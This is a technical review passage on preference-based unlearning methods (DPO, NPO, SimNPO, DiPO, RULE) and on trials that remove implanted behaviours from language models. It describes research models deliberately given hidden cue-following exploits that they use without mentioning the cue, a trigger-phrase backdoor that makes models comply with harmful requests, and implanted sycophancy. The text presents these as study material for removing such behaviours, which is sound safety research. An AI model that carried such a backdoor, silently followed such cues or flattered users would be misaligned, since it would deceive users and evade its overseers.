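Researchers also use preference losses in machine unlearning, to remove knowledge such as someone's private details or the text of a copyrighted novel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define success by comparison with a model retrained on everything except the forget set, the data to be removed. Retraining a large model after every deletion request costs too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing model and check how closely it resembles the retrained one.

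TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, makes this comparison practical by using invented facts. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and a second on all but 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. They apply an unlearning method to the first model, then compare the result with the second. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for whether the two models rate true and false answers alike. A value of 1 means the test finds no difference, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a detectable difference. Model utility combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts into a number between 0 and 1.

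### Preferring a refusal

The simplest way to use DPO to remove knowledge is to keep the ordinary DPO loss and make a refusal the preferred response and the original answer the rejected one. For example, if the question is what an invented author's father did for a living, the preferred response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is "He was a civil engineer".

These pairs teach the model to abstain when someone asks that question, without necessarily erasing the fact. Suppose the reference model gives the original answer a log-probability of −1 nat (a probability of 37 per cent) and the refusal −30 nats. After training, the model refuses 90 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The refusal has gained 29.9 nats and the answer has lost about 2.3, so the margin is 32 nats. At β = 0.1 the loss is 0.04, which is close to saturation. But when the model does not refuse, it is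 still as likely as before training to say that the father was a civil engineer.

An ablation by Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, shows how large this effect can be. Their method trains a model to give a safe reply to each forget question, lowers the probability of the original answer and protects the retain set. They measured how much of the original answer the model would complete word for word when given its opening. The score fell from 0.96 before unlearning to 0 after the full method. When they removed the term that lowers the original answer's probability, the score was 0.83, even though the model's replies matched the safe reply more closely than under the full method. This ablation used supervised training, so it overstates the problem for DPO, which does train against the original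 answer. But DPO applies a single weight to both raising the refusal's probability and lowering the answer's, and that weight shrinks as the gap between them grows. A large gain for the refusal can therefore stop the training against the answer.

Refusals can also spread to questions the model should still answer. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that template responses such as "I don't know" often cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of knowledge the model was meant to keep. This is probably because the preferred response is the same for every forget question, so the model could satisfy the loss equally well by learning to refuse all questions about authors or by learning which authors to refuse.

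### From DPO to negative preference optimisation

Unlearning methods often use no preferred response. The oldest of these, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising log π_θ(y | x) for each answer y in the forget set. This loss has no lower bound, and its gradient does not weaken as the answer becomes less likely. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, the gradient for the unwanted label is still about as large as the input even when the label has almost no probability, so each step moves the output by a roughly constant amount. In their TOFU runs with gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly and then fell, model utility dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

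Their remedy is NPO. They start from the DPO loss and delete the terms for the preferred response, because a forget set supplies only answers to avoid. The margin Δ then reduces to

d = log π_ref(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x),

the number of nats by which the forgotten answer has become less likely. With a constant factor of 2/β, the loss is

L = −(2/β) log σ(βd) = (2/β) log( 1 + ( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^β ).

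Its gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

∇L = w · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where w = 2σ(−βd).

At the start d is 0 and w is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, w falls towards zero. At β = 0.1, w is 0.54 after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. The loss keeps decreasing as the answer becomes less likely, but it cannot go below zero.

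As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 for any d, and NPO turns into gradient ascent. This also follows from the loss, which is approximately (2/β) log 2 − d for small β. The first term is a constant, so minimising the loss means minimising −d, and hence log π_θ(y | x).

Zhang and colleagues argue that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The fixed-Jacobian approximation from the discussion of saturation gives a sense of the difference. Under gradient ascent, d grows in proportion to the number of steps t, as d = Kt. Under NPO, dd/dt = 2Kσ(−βd), which integrates to

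d + (e^(βd) − 1)/β = 2Kt.

For large d, the distance grows with the logarithm of t. At β = 0.1, NPO takes about twice as many steps as gradient ascent to lower an answer's log-probability by 20 nats, and about 1,100 times as many to lower it by 100. The same fading can leave a DPO run short of the reference gap, but it is useful in unlearning, because an answer that has already fallen far doesn't need to be lowered further, and doing so damages the model.

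NPO slows model collapse but does not always prevent it. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, NPO alone reduced model utility from 0.62 to 0.07. Adding ordinary supervised training on the retain set raised it to 0.55. NPO also does not specify what the model should say instead. One of their NPO models answered a question about an author's awards by repeating "nor" over and over.

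### What SimNPO changes

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that NPO measures progress from the reference model. All answers start with a weight of 1, however well the model has memorised them. Later, two answers whose log-probabilities have each fallen by 10 nats get the same weight, even if one is still likely and the other was already unlikely at the start. NPO therefore gives too much weight to answers that are nearly forgotten and too little to those the model knows best. DPO has the same flaw on pairs with a large reference gap.

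Their version, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by length. Write a for the answer's average log-probability per token. In the form given by *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), the loss is

−(2/β) log σ( −βa − γ ),

where γ is a constant. The weight on the gradient of a is 2σ(βa + γ), so a higher γ keeps the push going for longer. With β = 1 and γ = 0, a memorised answer with an average of −0.1 nats per token starts with a weight of 0.95, and a poorly remembered one at −3 nats starts with 0.09.

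Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, criticise the fixed reference on similar grounds and work at the level of single tokens. They replace the reference probability with one minus the model's current probability for the token. With their β set to 1, each token's weight equals its probability, so a token at 90 per cent gets 90 times the weight of a token at 1 per cent.

A model can find an answer likely without having memorised it, but both methods assume that a likely answer is a remembered one. For example, a model that has never heard of an invented author may well guess that she writes in English. If English is also the correct answer, a loss that keeps lowering its probability moves the model away from the retrained model it should resemble. NPO's reference would not solve this, because it gives the answer's probability before unlearning, not the probability it would have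 had without the data.

In practice, SimNPO's advantage over NPO depends on the retain loss. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a benchmark that asks a model to forget the Harry Potter books. Without a retain loss, SimNPO removed everything, including all measured utility on other material, and NPO did almost as badly. With supervised training on the retain set, SimNPO cut the score for verbatim recall from 58.4 to 0.6, while NPO cut it to 21.1 at similar utility. When the retain loss was a KL penalty instead, NPO did better, with a score of 8.0 compared with 47.4 for SimNPO at equal utility.

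A forgetting score is therefore meaningless without a utility score. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) used both methods to try to make a Llama model forget 10 per cent of TOFU's authors. Each method reached a forgetting score of 0.97 out of 1, but with a model utility of zero.

### Substitute answers and substitute distributions

Another group of methods restores the preferred response but makes it a plausible alternative answer instead of a refusal. Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) is the best known. According to Ju and colleagues, AltPO was developed because negative feedback alone can produce inconsistent or low-quality responses. A substitute answer is also closer than a refusal to what a retrained model would produce, since a model with no training data about an author tends to make something up.

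The drawback is that training now rewards a false statement. This may be acceptable on a benchmark about invented people, but a developer deleting a real person's details is unlikely to want the model to make up new ones. Qin and colleagues add that good substitutes require knowledge of the subject or carefully designed prompts, which makes the method hard to apply elsewhere.

Their own method, distribution preference optimisation (DiPO), avoids writing substitutes. At each position in a forgotten answer, it takes the tokens to which the model gives the highest scores, for example the top 5 per cent. Lowering those scores gives a "forgetting" distribution over the next token, and raising them gives a "remembering" one. On the forget set, training prefers the first to the second, and on the retain set the preference is reversed. Written out, the forget loss is

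−log σ( β Σ_t [ E_f log(π_θ/π_ref) − E_m log(π_θ/π_ref) ] ),

where E_f and E_m are averages over the forgetting and remembering distributions at position t. This is the DPO loss with the log-ratio of each response replaced by an average over possible next tokens. It still measures change from the reference model and still saturates. The difference is that the preferred side now covers the whole vocabulary, so the loss gives some direction to the probability taken from the original answer.

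### DPO against other methods on TOFU

NPO was a clear advance in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues used it to report the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of TOFU. Earlier methods were failing to forget even 10 per cent. More recent comparisons include DPO with newer methods. Qin and colleagues averaged five runs of each method, using the epoch with the best forget quality. Every method in this table also trains on the retain set.

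| Method | Forget quality, 1% of authors | Utility, 1% | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.001 | 0.62 | under 0.000001 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.000003 | 0.48 |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.58 | under 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DiPO | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

DPO did tolerably with two authors to forget but failed with twenty, when the model lost nearly all its utility and still did not resemble the retrained model. If the preferred responses were refusals, as is usual for DPO on TOFU, this fits the idea that refusing spreads as the forget set grows. AltPO's best run on the 10 per cent forget set reached a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56, well ahead of DPO, so the choice of preferred response appears to matter a great deal.

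DiPO's lead was smaller on real text. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, DiPO lowered the model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget from 62.9 to 53.2, while a retrained model scored 33.1. NPO with a retain loss lowered the score to 54.6 and removed more of the knowledge the model should have kept, with a retain score of 40.5 against 51.5 for DiPO.

Forget quality penalises any difference from the retrained model, including forgetting too much, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model retains the knowledge. In Ju and colleagues' runs with 5 per cent of the authors, the untouched model scored about 10⁻¹², while gradient ascent, which left almost none of the answers recoverable, scored about 10⁻¹¹⁹.

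Another method, RULE, teaches refusal through reinforcement learning. It first fine-tunes the model on refusals, then trains it with GRPO, rewarding refusals on forget questions and correct answers on closely related questions that the model should still answer. Pang and colleagues compared RULE with DPO in a test where Llama-2-7B had to forget 1 per cent of the authors in the TOFU dataset. In this comparison, overlap measures how much of the original answer appears in the model's response.

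| Method | Forget quality | Overlap with original answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| DPO with a retain loss | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| RULE | 0.165 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

Of the three unlearning methods, only RULE was indistinguishable from retraining on the test at the usual threshold. DPO still did well on the other two measures, with half the overlap of NPO and no loss of utility. Both DPO and RULE had less overlap than the retrained model, as one would expect of models that refuse, because the retrained model's wrong guesses share some wording with the true answers.

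Absolute scores differ widely between the two TOFU comparisons. On the same 1 per cent task, NPO with a retain loss has a forget quality of 0.71 in one and 0.003 in the other. Differences in the base model and training settings presumably explain this gap, and they can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method does. RULE's advantage may also come partly from its extra data, since the related questions show the model where refusing should stop.

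The GRPO stage seems to increase forgetting beyond what refusal training achieves alone. On RWKU, which tests forgetting of 200 real celebrities, fine-tuning on refusals lowered the overlap score from 76.9 to 57.1, and GRPO lowered it further to 27.7. NPO with a KL retain loss reached 45.4. RULE kept slightly less neighbouring knowledge than NPO (73.7 against 77.6), and its lead in forgetting was smaller on adversarial questions (38.3 against 43.2).

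GRPO's updates fade for a different reason from DPO's. They vanish when all the sampled responses to a question get the same reward, which usually happens once the model handles that question well but also happens if every response fails. Pang and colleagues' extension of RULE stores groups of low-scoring responses and trains on them again later. In the Harry Potter test, this raised the score for retained knowledge from 46.3 to 56.2 without reducing forgetting.

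### The same facts in other words and in pictures

In the broadest comparison, *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 real people, places and works that models could recognise by name and from a photograph. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads text and images, to forget facts about these subjects. Gradient ascent and NPO made true passages less probable, refusal tuning used SFT on replies such as "I don't know", and DPO trained the model to prefer passages with altered facts to the true ones. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after text-only training of all its weights.

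| Method | Direct questions | Paraphrased | Two-step | Facts to retain | Direct, with a photo instead of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.0 | 69.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| Refusal tuning | 52.9 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 70.1 | 72.6 |

DPO removed the least target knowledge and preserved the most other knowledge, and the ranking was the same in a 32-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues judge that refusal tuning best balances the two. However, the methods differ less than the ranking suggests. For each point of other knowledge lost, DPO and NPO each removed 2.4 points of target knowledge, refusal tuning removed 2.6 and gradient ascent removed only 1.6. DPO may have made much the same trade-off as NPO but changed the model less,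 in which case a lower β or longer training could have brought its results closer to NPO's.

DPO did not collapse here as it did on TOFU, even with 13,173 pairs. The altered passages may have helped because they vary, unlike a stock refusal, though the task and model also differed.

None of the methods came close to removing the facts. Even after NPO, the model answered half the direct questions and more of the paraphrased ones. When a photograph replaced the name, most of the forgetting disappeared. In one example, the DPO model replied that it did not know where Taylor Swift was born, but named West Reading when shown her picture. Training on text with images transferred better to text-only questions, though it also lost some of its effect.

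Prenkaj and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and add small networks that dampen selected neurons when a prompt touches on the subject to be forgotten. On RWKU's adversarial questions, recall was 0.052 with this method, against 0.250 for the best of the other methods, none of which was DPO. Deleting the added networks restores the original model exactly, so the method blocks access to the knowledge more thoroughly but does not erase it, although Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone.

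### How far this carries over to behaviours

Most correct answers about Taylor Swift's birthplace contain the words "West Reading", so a preference loss that lowers the probability of those words covers most ways of stating the fact. Flattery is harder to target because it can take forms with almost no words in common, such as "Yes, it was Weybridge", "You're right, as usual" and a long essay that adopts the user's mistake without saying so. If forgetting a fact weakens when the question is merely reworded, training against a few examples of flattery should generalise even less reliably, unless it happens to affect something inside the model that all forms of flattery share.

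Whether a behaviour is unwanted also depends on context, which usually isn't true of a fact to be forgotten. A developer who wants a model to forget West Reading wants it gone from every answer, but "Yes, that's right" is flattery only when the user is wrong. NPO applied to examples of caving would also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right. The retain set would have to include many examples of agreeing with such users, and it is much harder to know when a retain set covers enough cases for a behaviour than for a fact.

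Knowledge removal can also be judged against a model retrained without the relevant documents. This isn't possible for sycophancy, because the habit doesn't come from an identifiable set of documents. Model organisms are a partial exception, because researchers who implant a behaviour still have the original model and can compare the repaired one with it.

DPO is better suited to removing behaviours than facts in one way, which is that a good preferred response can be easier to find. When the aim is to forget a fact, a refusal can spread to other questions, and a substitute answer is false. With sycophancy, the preferred response can be the model's own answer to the neutral question, which is both true and within the model's abilities. NPO doesn't use a preferred response, so it can't make use of that answer. It also has a poor record of preserving utility without a retain loss, which is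 a reason for caution in using it on habits such as deception, where later trials test it directly. DPO's weak results on TOFU may be due to the use of refusals as the target, and so may be a poor guide to how it would perform with honest answers.

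## Trials on implanted exploits: DPO against supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The broadest comparison of repair methods on models with implanted behaviours comes from a 2026 technical report on removing hidden objectives, which is also the source of the code-snippet exploit described at the start. The researchers implanted three exploits in three models and tried to remove each with DPO and four other methods. DPO left the exploit almost untouched in eight of nine cases. They attribute this to saturation, which can explain the failures at high β but probably not those at low β.

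### Three exploits and five clean-up methods

All three exploits use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a cue before each question that points to one of the answers. In the grader exploit, the cue is that Python code snippet. In the metadata exploit, it is a block of XML, a format for labelling data, with the answer filled in. In the authority exploit, it is the opinion of an invented expert. The researchers call this last exploit sycophancy, though the model defers to a third party rather than the user.

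They implanted each exploit with three epochs of SFT on questions whose target answer was the cued one. The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Afterwards, the models gave the cued answer 98.5 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the cue.

To remove the exploits, the researchers reused the pool of 2,000 questions and the same kinds of cue, but changed the labels to the correct answers. They trained the models on these labels with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and self-distillation (SDFT), in which a model learns from a teacher version of itself. The table shows each method's percentage-point reduction in the exploit rate, in the order grader, metadata, authority. The figures for the two smaller models are averages of up to three runs.

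| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5 / 73.6 / 70.6 | 93.3 / 87.8 / 94.4 | 89.0 / 87.5 / 90.0 |
| DPO | 0 / 3.7 / 0 | 2.5 / 0.6 / 0 | 1.0 / 68.0 / 2.0 |
| GRPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53.1 / 57.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 0 |
| PPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 49.7 / 75.4 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 0 |
| SDFT | 8.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 70.4 / 22.5 / 11.4 | not tested |

A model that ignores the cue still sometimes picks the cued answer by mistake, so removing the exploit does not require a reduction of 100 points. Before implantation, the two smaller models chose the cued answer 13 to 25 per cent of the time on the grader and metadata questions. SFT therefore removed most of the implanted behaviour, and in Llama it reduced the grader exploit to well below its original rate.

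The conditions suited SFT because the researchers knew exactly what they had implanted and drew the clean-up questions from the same pool as the implant. They acknowledge that SFT may have worked best only because it overwrites whatever a model learned before on the same kind of text. A developer who finds an unwanted habit in a real model rarely has such well-matched data. But DPO used equally well-matched data and still failed, so the matched data cannot explain the difference between the two methods.

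### Why reinforcement learning depended on luck

GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and GRPO samples n independent responses. The probability that the group gives no signal is then

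(1 − p)^n + p^n,

a result that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives for rewards with two possible values. With eight samples, more than half of all groups are useless once p falls below about 8 per cent.

The models with implanted exploits were far below that. The researchers sampled a group of eight answers to each of 30 prompts, and every answer followed the cue. They then raised the temperature, the number by which the model's logits are divided before sampling, to make unlikely answers more common. At a temperature of 2, one Llama model departed from the cue in two of the 30 groups and another in three, while Qwen still never did. In the failed training runs, no step had any usable signal.

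These counts give a rough estimate of the reference gap g. Two or three groups in 30 means that about 1 per cent of Llama's answers departed from the cue, which is a log-odds of about 4.5 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so the gap at the normal temperature was around 9 nats. Qwen had no departures in 240 samples, which implies a gap of at least about 9 nats. The estimate assumes that a single token decides the answer and that all prompts are alike. It also counts every departure from the cue, correct or not, so the gap to the correct answer may be a few nats larger.

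With a gap of 9 nats, the model departs from the cue about once in 8,000 answers. A full pass through the data, with eight samples for each of 2,000 questions, would therefore produce about two departures. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, GRPO gives it a large positive score (2.6 standard deviations above the group mean), which makes further correct answers more likely. A run can therefore improve quickly or not at all, depending on whether a correct answer appears.

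The results for Llama fit this account. GRPO reduced the grader exploit by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds, but not at all with the third. PPO reduced the metadata exploit by 98, 96 and 32 points. Variety in the starting models does not explain these differences, because GRPO failed on the seed whose starting model departed from the cue in three groups and worked on a seed whose model departed in two. The average reduction across all the GRPO and PPO conditions was 13 points, which obscures the differences between seeds.

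Why PPO should fail in the same way is less obvious. Standard PPO has a value function, so it could make uniformly bad answers less likely until that function learned to predict their low rewards. However, the researchers attribute PPO's failures to zero advantages within groups. Their version probably also compared responses within a group, which would make it more like GRPO than standard PPO is.

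They also tried sampling at higher temperatures during training, which never helped on the grader exploit. On the metadata exploit, a temperature of 1.5 with eight samples per prompt let GRPO remove the exploit completely and PPO remove 96.6 points, but with 16 samples the reduction went back to zero. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the signal, but this seems unlikely. Under the GRPO formula, a single correct answer in a group of 16 contributes about a quarter less to the average update than one in a group of eight, but such groups should be about twice as common. Chance is a better explanation, given how much the outcome varied between seeds.

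### What SFT does differently on a one-letter answer

On a multiple-choice question, SFT and DPO are more closely related than they look. Suppose that only the correct letter and the cued letter have any real probability. The SFT loss on the correct letter is then

−log σ( Δ − g ),

because Δ − g is the trained model's log-odds in favour of that letter. This is also HyPO's loss on such a pair at β = 1. SFT raises one letter at the expense of the other, just as a preference loss does, but it measures the model's actual odds instead of the change from the reference model.

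SFT pushes on the margin with strength σ(g − Δ). When g is 9 nats, this starts at 0.9999 and is still 0.5 when the two letters are equally likely. DPO's push weakens as Δ grows, regardless of g. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of measuring progress from a reference model that has the exploit. It is less informative about open-ended answers, where a supervised target is only one of many acceptable wordings and the unwanted behaviour can take many forms.

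### Does saturation explain the failure?

The researchers argue that the DPO margin saturates, so the loss converges while the model still gives the exploit answer as often as before, and they describe the exploit's probability as provably unchanged. This cannot be true of DPO in general, because with one-sided labels the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though a run may still stall before Δ reaches g.

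The researchers also ran DPO at β = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for 2, 5 and 10 epochs, on the grader exploit in Qwen and both the grader and metadata exploits in Llama. In 35 of the 36 runs, the exploit rate did not fall. In the other, Llama on the metadata exploit at β = 0.01 for 10 epochs, it fell by 0.6 points. They conclude that the failure is structural and not due to tuning.

The next table shows the predicted effect of saturation for a gap of 9 nats. The second column gives the strength of the push when the two answers become equally likely, as a share of its initial strength. The last column gives the amount of training needed to reach that point, relative to the amount needed at β = 0.1, using the fixed-Jacobian approximation for SGD.

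| β | Push remaining at 9 nats | Loss at 9 nats | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.65 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 34 |

Saturation is a good explanation at β = 1, where the push has almost vanished long before the correct answer catches up, and even ten epochs might not be enough. It may contribute at β = 0.5. By the time the correct answer catches up, more than half of the push would remain at β = 0.1, and nearly all of it at β = 0.01. The margin would have to reach about 530 nats for the push at β = 0.01 to fall to 1 per cent of its initial strength. If the gap between two letters were anywhere near that large, Llama would never have produced the correct answers that GRPO needed to get started.

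Something else must therefore have held back the runs at low β. The most likely cause, though this is an inference, is that the steps were too small or too few. The sweep varied β and the number of epochs but not the learning rate. Ten epochs on 2,000 questions also gave the model only about 20,000 pairs to train on, counting repeats, roughly a tenth of the number in Kruzhilov's runs on HelpSteer3. Under plain SGD, the first update at β = 0.01 would be about 200 times weaker than in SFT, because its weight starts at 0.005 instead of almost 1. AdamW would remove most of that difference but could not make up for too low a learning rate.

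A learning rate that is too low can make a method appear ineffective. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, part of a blog series on removing implanted sycophancy from Qwen3-8B, GRPO changed nothing in 576 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but at 0.00002 it gave one of the two best results in the series. The blogger had seen the same effect with SimPO. These runs used a different behaviour and different methods, so they show only that this can happen.

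Training could also have built the margin on other tokens if the responses contained more than the answer letter, as can happen with long answers. A fault in the training code could also produce zeros across a whole sweep. Measuring Δ and g on the answer letter alone would help separate these cases. A margin stuck at 1 or 2 nats at β = 0.01 would point to small steps, while a large total margin with no change on the letter would point to the other tokens. A developer whose DPO run changes nothing should check this before concluding that DPO cannot remove the behaviour.

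### The 20-billion-parameter runs

The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to interpret because the model already followed the cues before implantation. Its exploit rate was 91.5 per cent on the grader questions, 88.5 on metadata and 98 on authority, so implantation added only 2 to 10.5 points. When SFT brought the grader rate down to 9.5 per cent, it taught the model to ignore cues that the original usually followed, rather than restoring the original model.

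In a follow-up that shares an author, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model switched to a planted wrong answer on only 26 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer. The starting rate evidently depends heavily on how researchers write the cues and count the exploits. The follow-up does not test DPO or prove a theorem about it.

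The reported training loss is also inconsistent with standard DPO. On GPT-OSS-20B, the "DPO loss" fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard loss starts at 0.69 and can never be negative, so the training code must have logged or minimised some other quantity. If training minimised that quantity, saturation is an odd diagnosis, because a saturated DPO loss flattens out near zero.

These doubts also apply to DPO's one success, which cut the metadata exploit in this model from 99 to 31 per cent. The saturation argument does not predict this success, because the metadata exploit was about as firmly established as the grader exploit (99 against 98.5 per cent), on which DPO gained 1 point. The metadata exploit had the lowest rate of the three before implantation, which might have made it easier to reverse, but the sweep did not include this model. The evidence against DPO in this study therefore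 comes mainly from Qwen and Llama, which the researchers trained on a separate system.

### What later training did to the exploits

The researchers then continued training the cleaned models on new questions to see whether the exploits would come back. Their methods included SFT aimed at general capability and DPO on pairs that depend on the outcome (here, the final answer). The table gives average exploit rates on held-out questions for Qwen and Llama, pooled over the three exploits and two sources of training data.

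| Clean-up method | Before later training | After later SFT | After later DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3% | 32.7% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 88.7% | 36.1% | 95.6% |
| GRPO | 70.2% | 34.9% | 73.3% |
| PPO | 66.9% | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| SDFT | 81.9% | 35.5% | 86.2% |

Ordinary training generally did not bring the exploits back, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Later SFT reduced them after every clean-up method, and all five groups ended within 4 points of one another, so DPO's failed clean-up made almost no difference to the final rate. Later GRPO reduced the rate by 0.3 to 13.6 points, and reduced it more when the training questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, than when they came from MMLU.

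SFT on new questions cut an exploit rate from 89 to 36 per cent, so these exploits were easy for SFT to overwrite, and the precisely matched clean-up data was not essential to its success in the main comparison. The exploits took only three epochs to implant, so they may not be deeply rooted. That makes DPO's failure more striking, but it also makes them a weak test of whether SFT could remove a behaviour learned over a long training run.

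The later DPO runs raised the exploit rate by 3 to 7 points on average. The increase was much larger in GPT-OSS-20B, where later DPO raised the metadata exploit rate from 31 back up to 90.5 per cent, undoing the one successful DPO clean-up. This is a single result in the model with the unexplained loss, but it is still a reason to measure the behaviour again after every later stage of training, including unrelated stages.

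The starting rates in this table also differ from those in the main comparison, although both use held-out questions. In the main comparison, Qwen and Llama had an average exploit rate of about 20 per cent after SFT and 99 per cent after DPO. In this table, the SFT-cleaned models start at 47 per cent and the DPO-cleaned models at 89. SFT's lead over DPO is therefore about 79 points in the main comparison and about 41 in this table. The rates for untouched models also differ between measurements, ranging from 13 to 25 per cent in one set and from 33 to 44 in another.

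The researchers compare SFT-cleaned models, at 26 to 34 per cent, with the higher of those two baselines. They find no significant difference and conclude that SFT erased the exploit. The models behaved alike on the test questions, but they could still differ internally or in how fast they would relearn the exploit. The work is ongoing, and the researchers say the results may change.

### Trials with a different ranking

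Other trials show that DPO can suppress a behaviour that SFT implanted. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen3 models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. An ordinary round of DPO at β = 0.1 then brought the rate of compliance close to zero, even though the preference data did not contain the trigger. They describe the behaviour as deactivated rather than eliminated, but they saw no limit like the one DPO reached in the hidden-objectives study.

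The sycophancy series found much the same with a behaviour closer to the authority exploit. In the first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the blogger used SFT to make Qwen3-8B agree with users' mistakes, which raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. DPO on 3,074 pairs, with the sycophantic model as the reference, lowered the score to 0.268. In a test that challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong alternative, the sycophantic model gave in 60 per cent of the time before DPO and 26 per cent after, the same rate as the original model. DPO did less well when the user suggested a wrong answer at the outset, lowering the score from 0.604 to 0.447, still above the original 0.393.

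The reference gap may explain much of the contrast. A model that gives in 60 per cent of the time has log-odds of only 0.4 nats in favour of giving in, and a shift of about 1.5 nats lowers the rate to 26 per cent. The exploit models in the hidden-objectives study needed a shift of at least 9 nats just to reach 50 per cent. These figures are averages over many prompts, and the two studies also differ in model, learning rate and answer length, so this explanation is plausible but has not been tested in a controlled comparison. It still suggests that developers should measure early on how often a behaviour occurs before clean-up. A model that misbehaves 60 per cent of the time needs much less training to correct than one that misbehaves 99.99 per cent of the time, although both can appear to be models that usually misbehave.

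The same reasoning applies to GRPO. The sycophantic Qwen3-8B gave varied answers, and a separate reward model scored them on a continuous scale, so most groups contained answers with different rewards to learn from. GRPO lowered the sycophancy score to 0.169, well below the original model's 0.256. When the reward could take only two values, half of the groups had identical rewards by the middle of training, and the sycophancy score ended at 0.312. The run with the continuous reward reduced accuracy on questions asked without pressure to 53.1 per cent, compared with 61.6 for the original model and 57.7 after DPO.

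He and colleagues also implanted a less complete exploit, with rates of about 70 per cent. GRPO without preparatory SFT cut the rate to 6.6 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, but in Qwen3-4B it left the rate at 74.8 per cent and badly damaged accuracy. Varied samples therefore aren't always enough for GRPO to remove an exploit.

*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a later post in the sycophancy series, reverses the ranking of SFT and DPO. The blogger had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite the sycophantic model's answers according to seven written principles, such as not changing an answer merely because the user disagrees. SFT on 2,683 of these rewritten answers left the sycophancy score at 0.348. DPO, with the same rewritten answers as preferred and the model's original answers as rejected, lowered it to 0.166, the best score in the series.

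The blogger concludes that a model learns more from the contrast between good and bad responses than from imitating good ones. After SFT, the model copied the measured tone of the rewritten answers but often still agreed with whatever the user seemed to like. The conclusion is plausible for open-ended answers, where raising the probability of one good response does not single out what was wrong with the bad one. SFT does not have this problem on a multiple-choice question, because the two responses differ only in the letter.

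However, DPO trained for four times as many steps as SFT (160 against 40), at the same learning rate. The rewritten answers were also longer than the originals, with a median of 432 characters against 368. The blogger acknowledges that the DPO model may have learned to write longer answers and that the judge may have favoured them. The experiment covers one model, and nobody has repeated it with equal numbers of steps.

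DPO has also changed models more than SFT in work on other behaviours. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested how well models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learn to follow a supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in earlier training. DPO produced the largest gains, SFT moderate ones and GRPO small ones. DPO's failures on implanted exploits therefore do not show that it is generally unable to change model behaviour.

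Training that strongly changes a model's behaviour can also weaken its other abilities. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods for restoring safe behaviour in deliberately misaligned models. It found that DPO reduced general usefulness the most, particularly in Llama 3.1.

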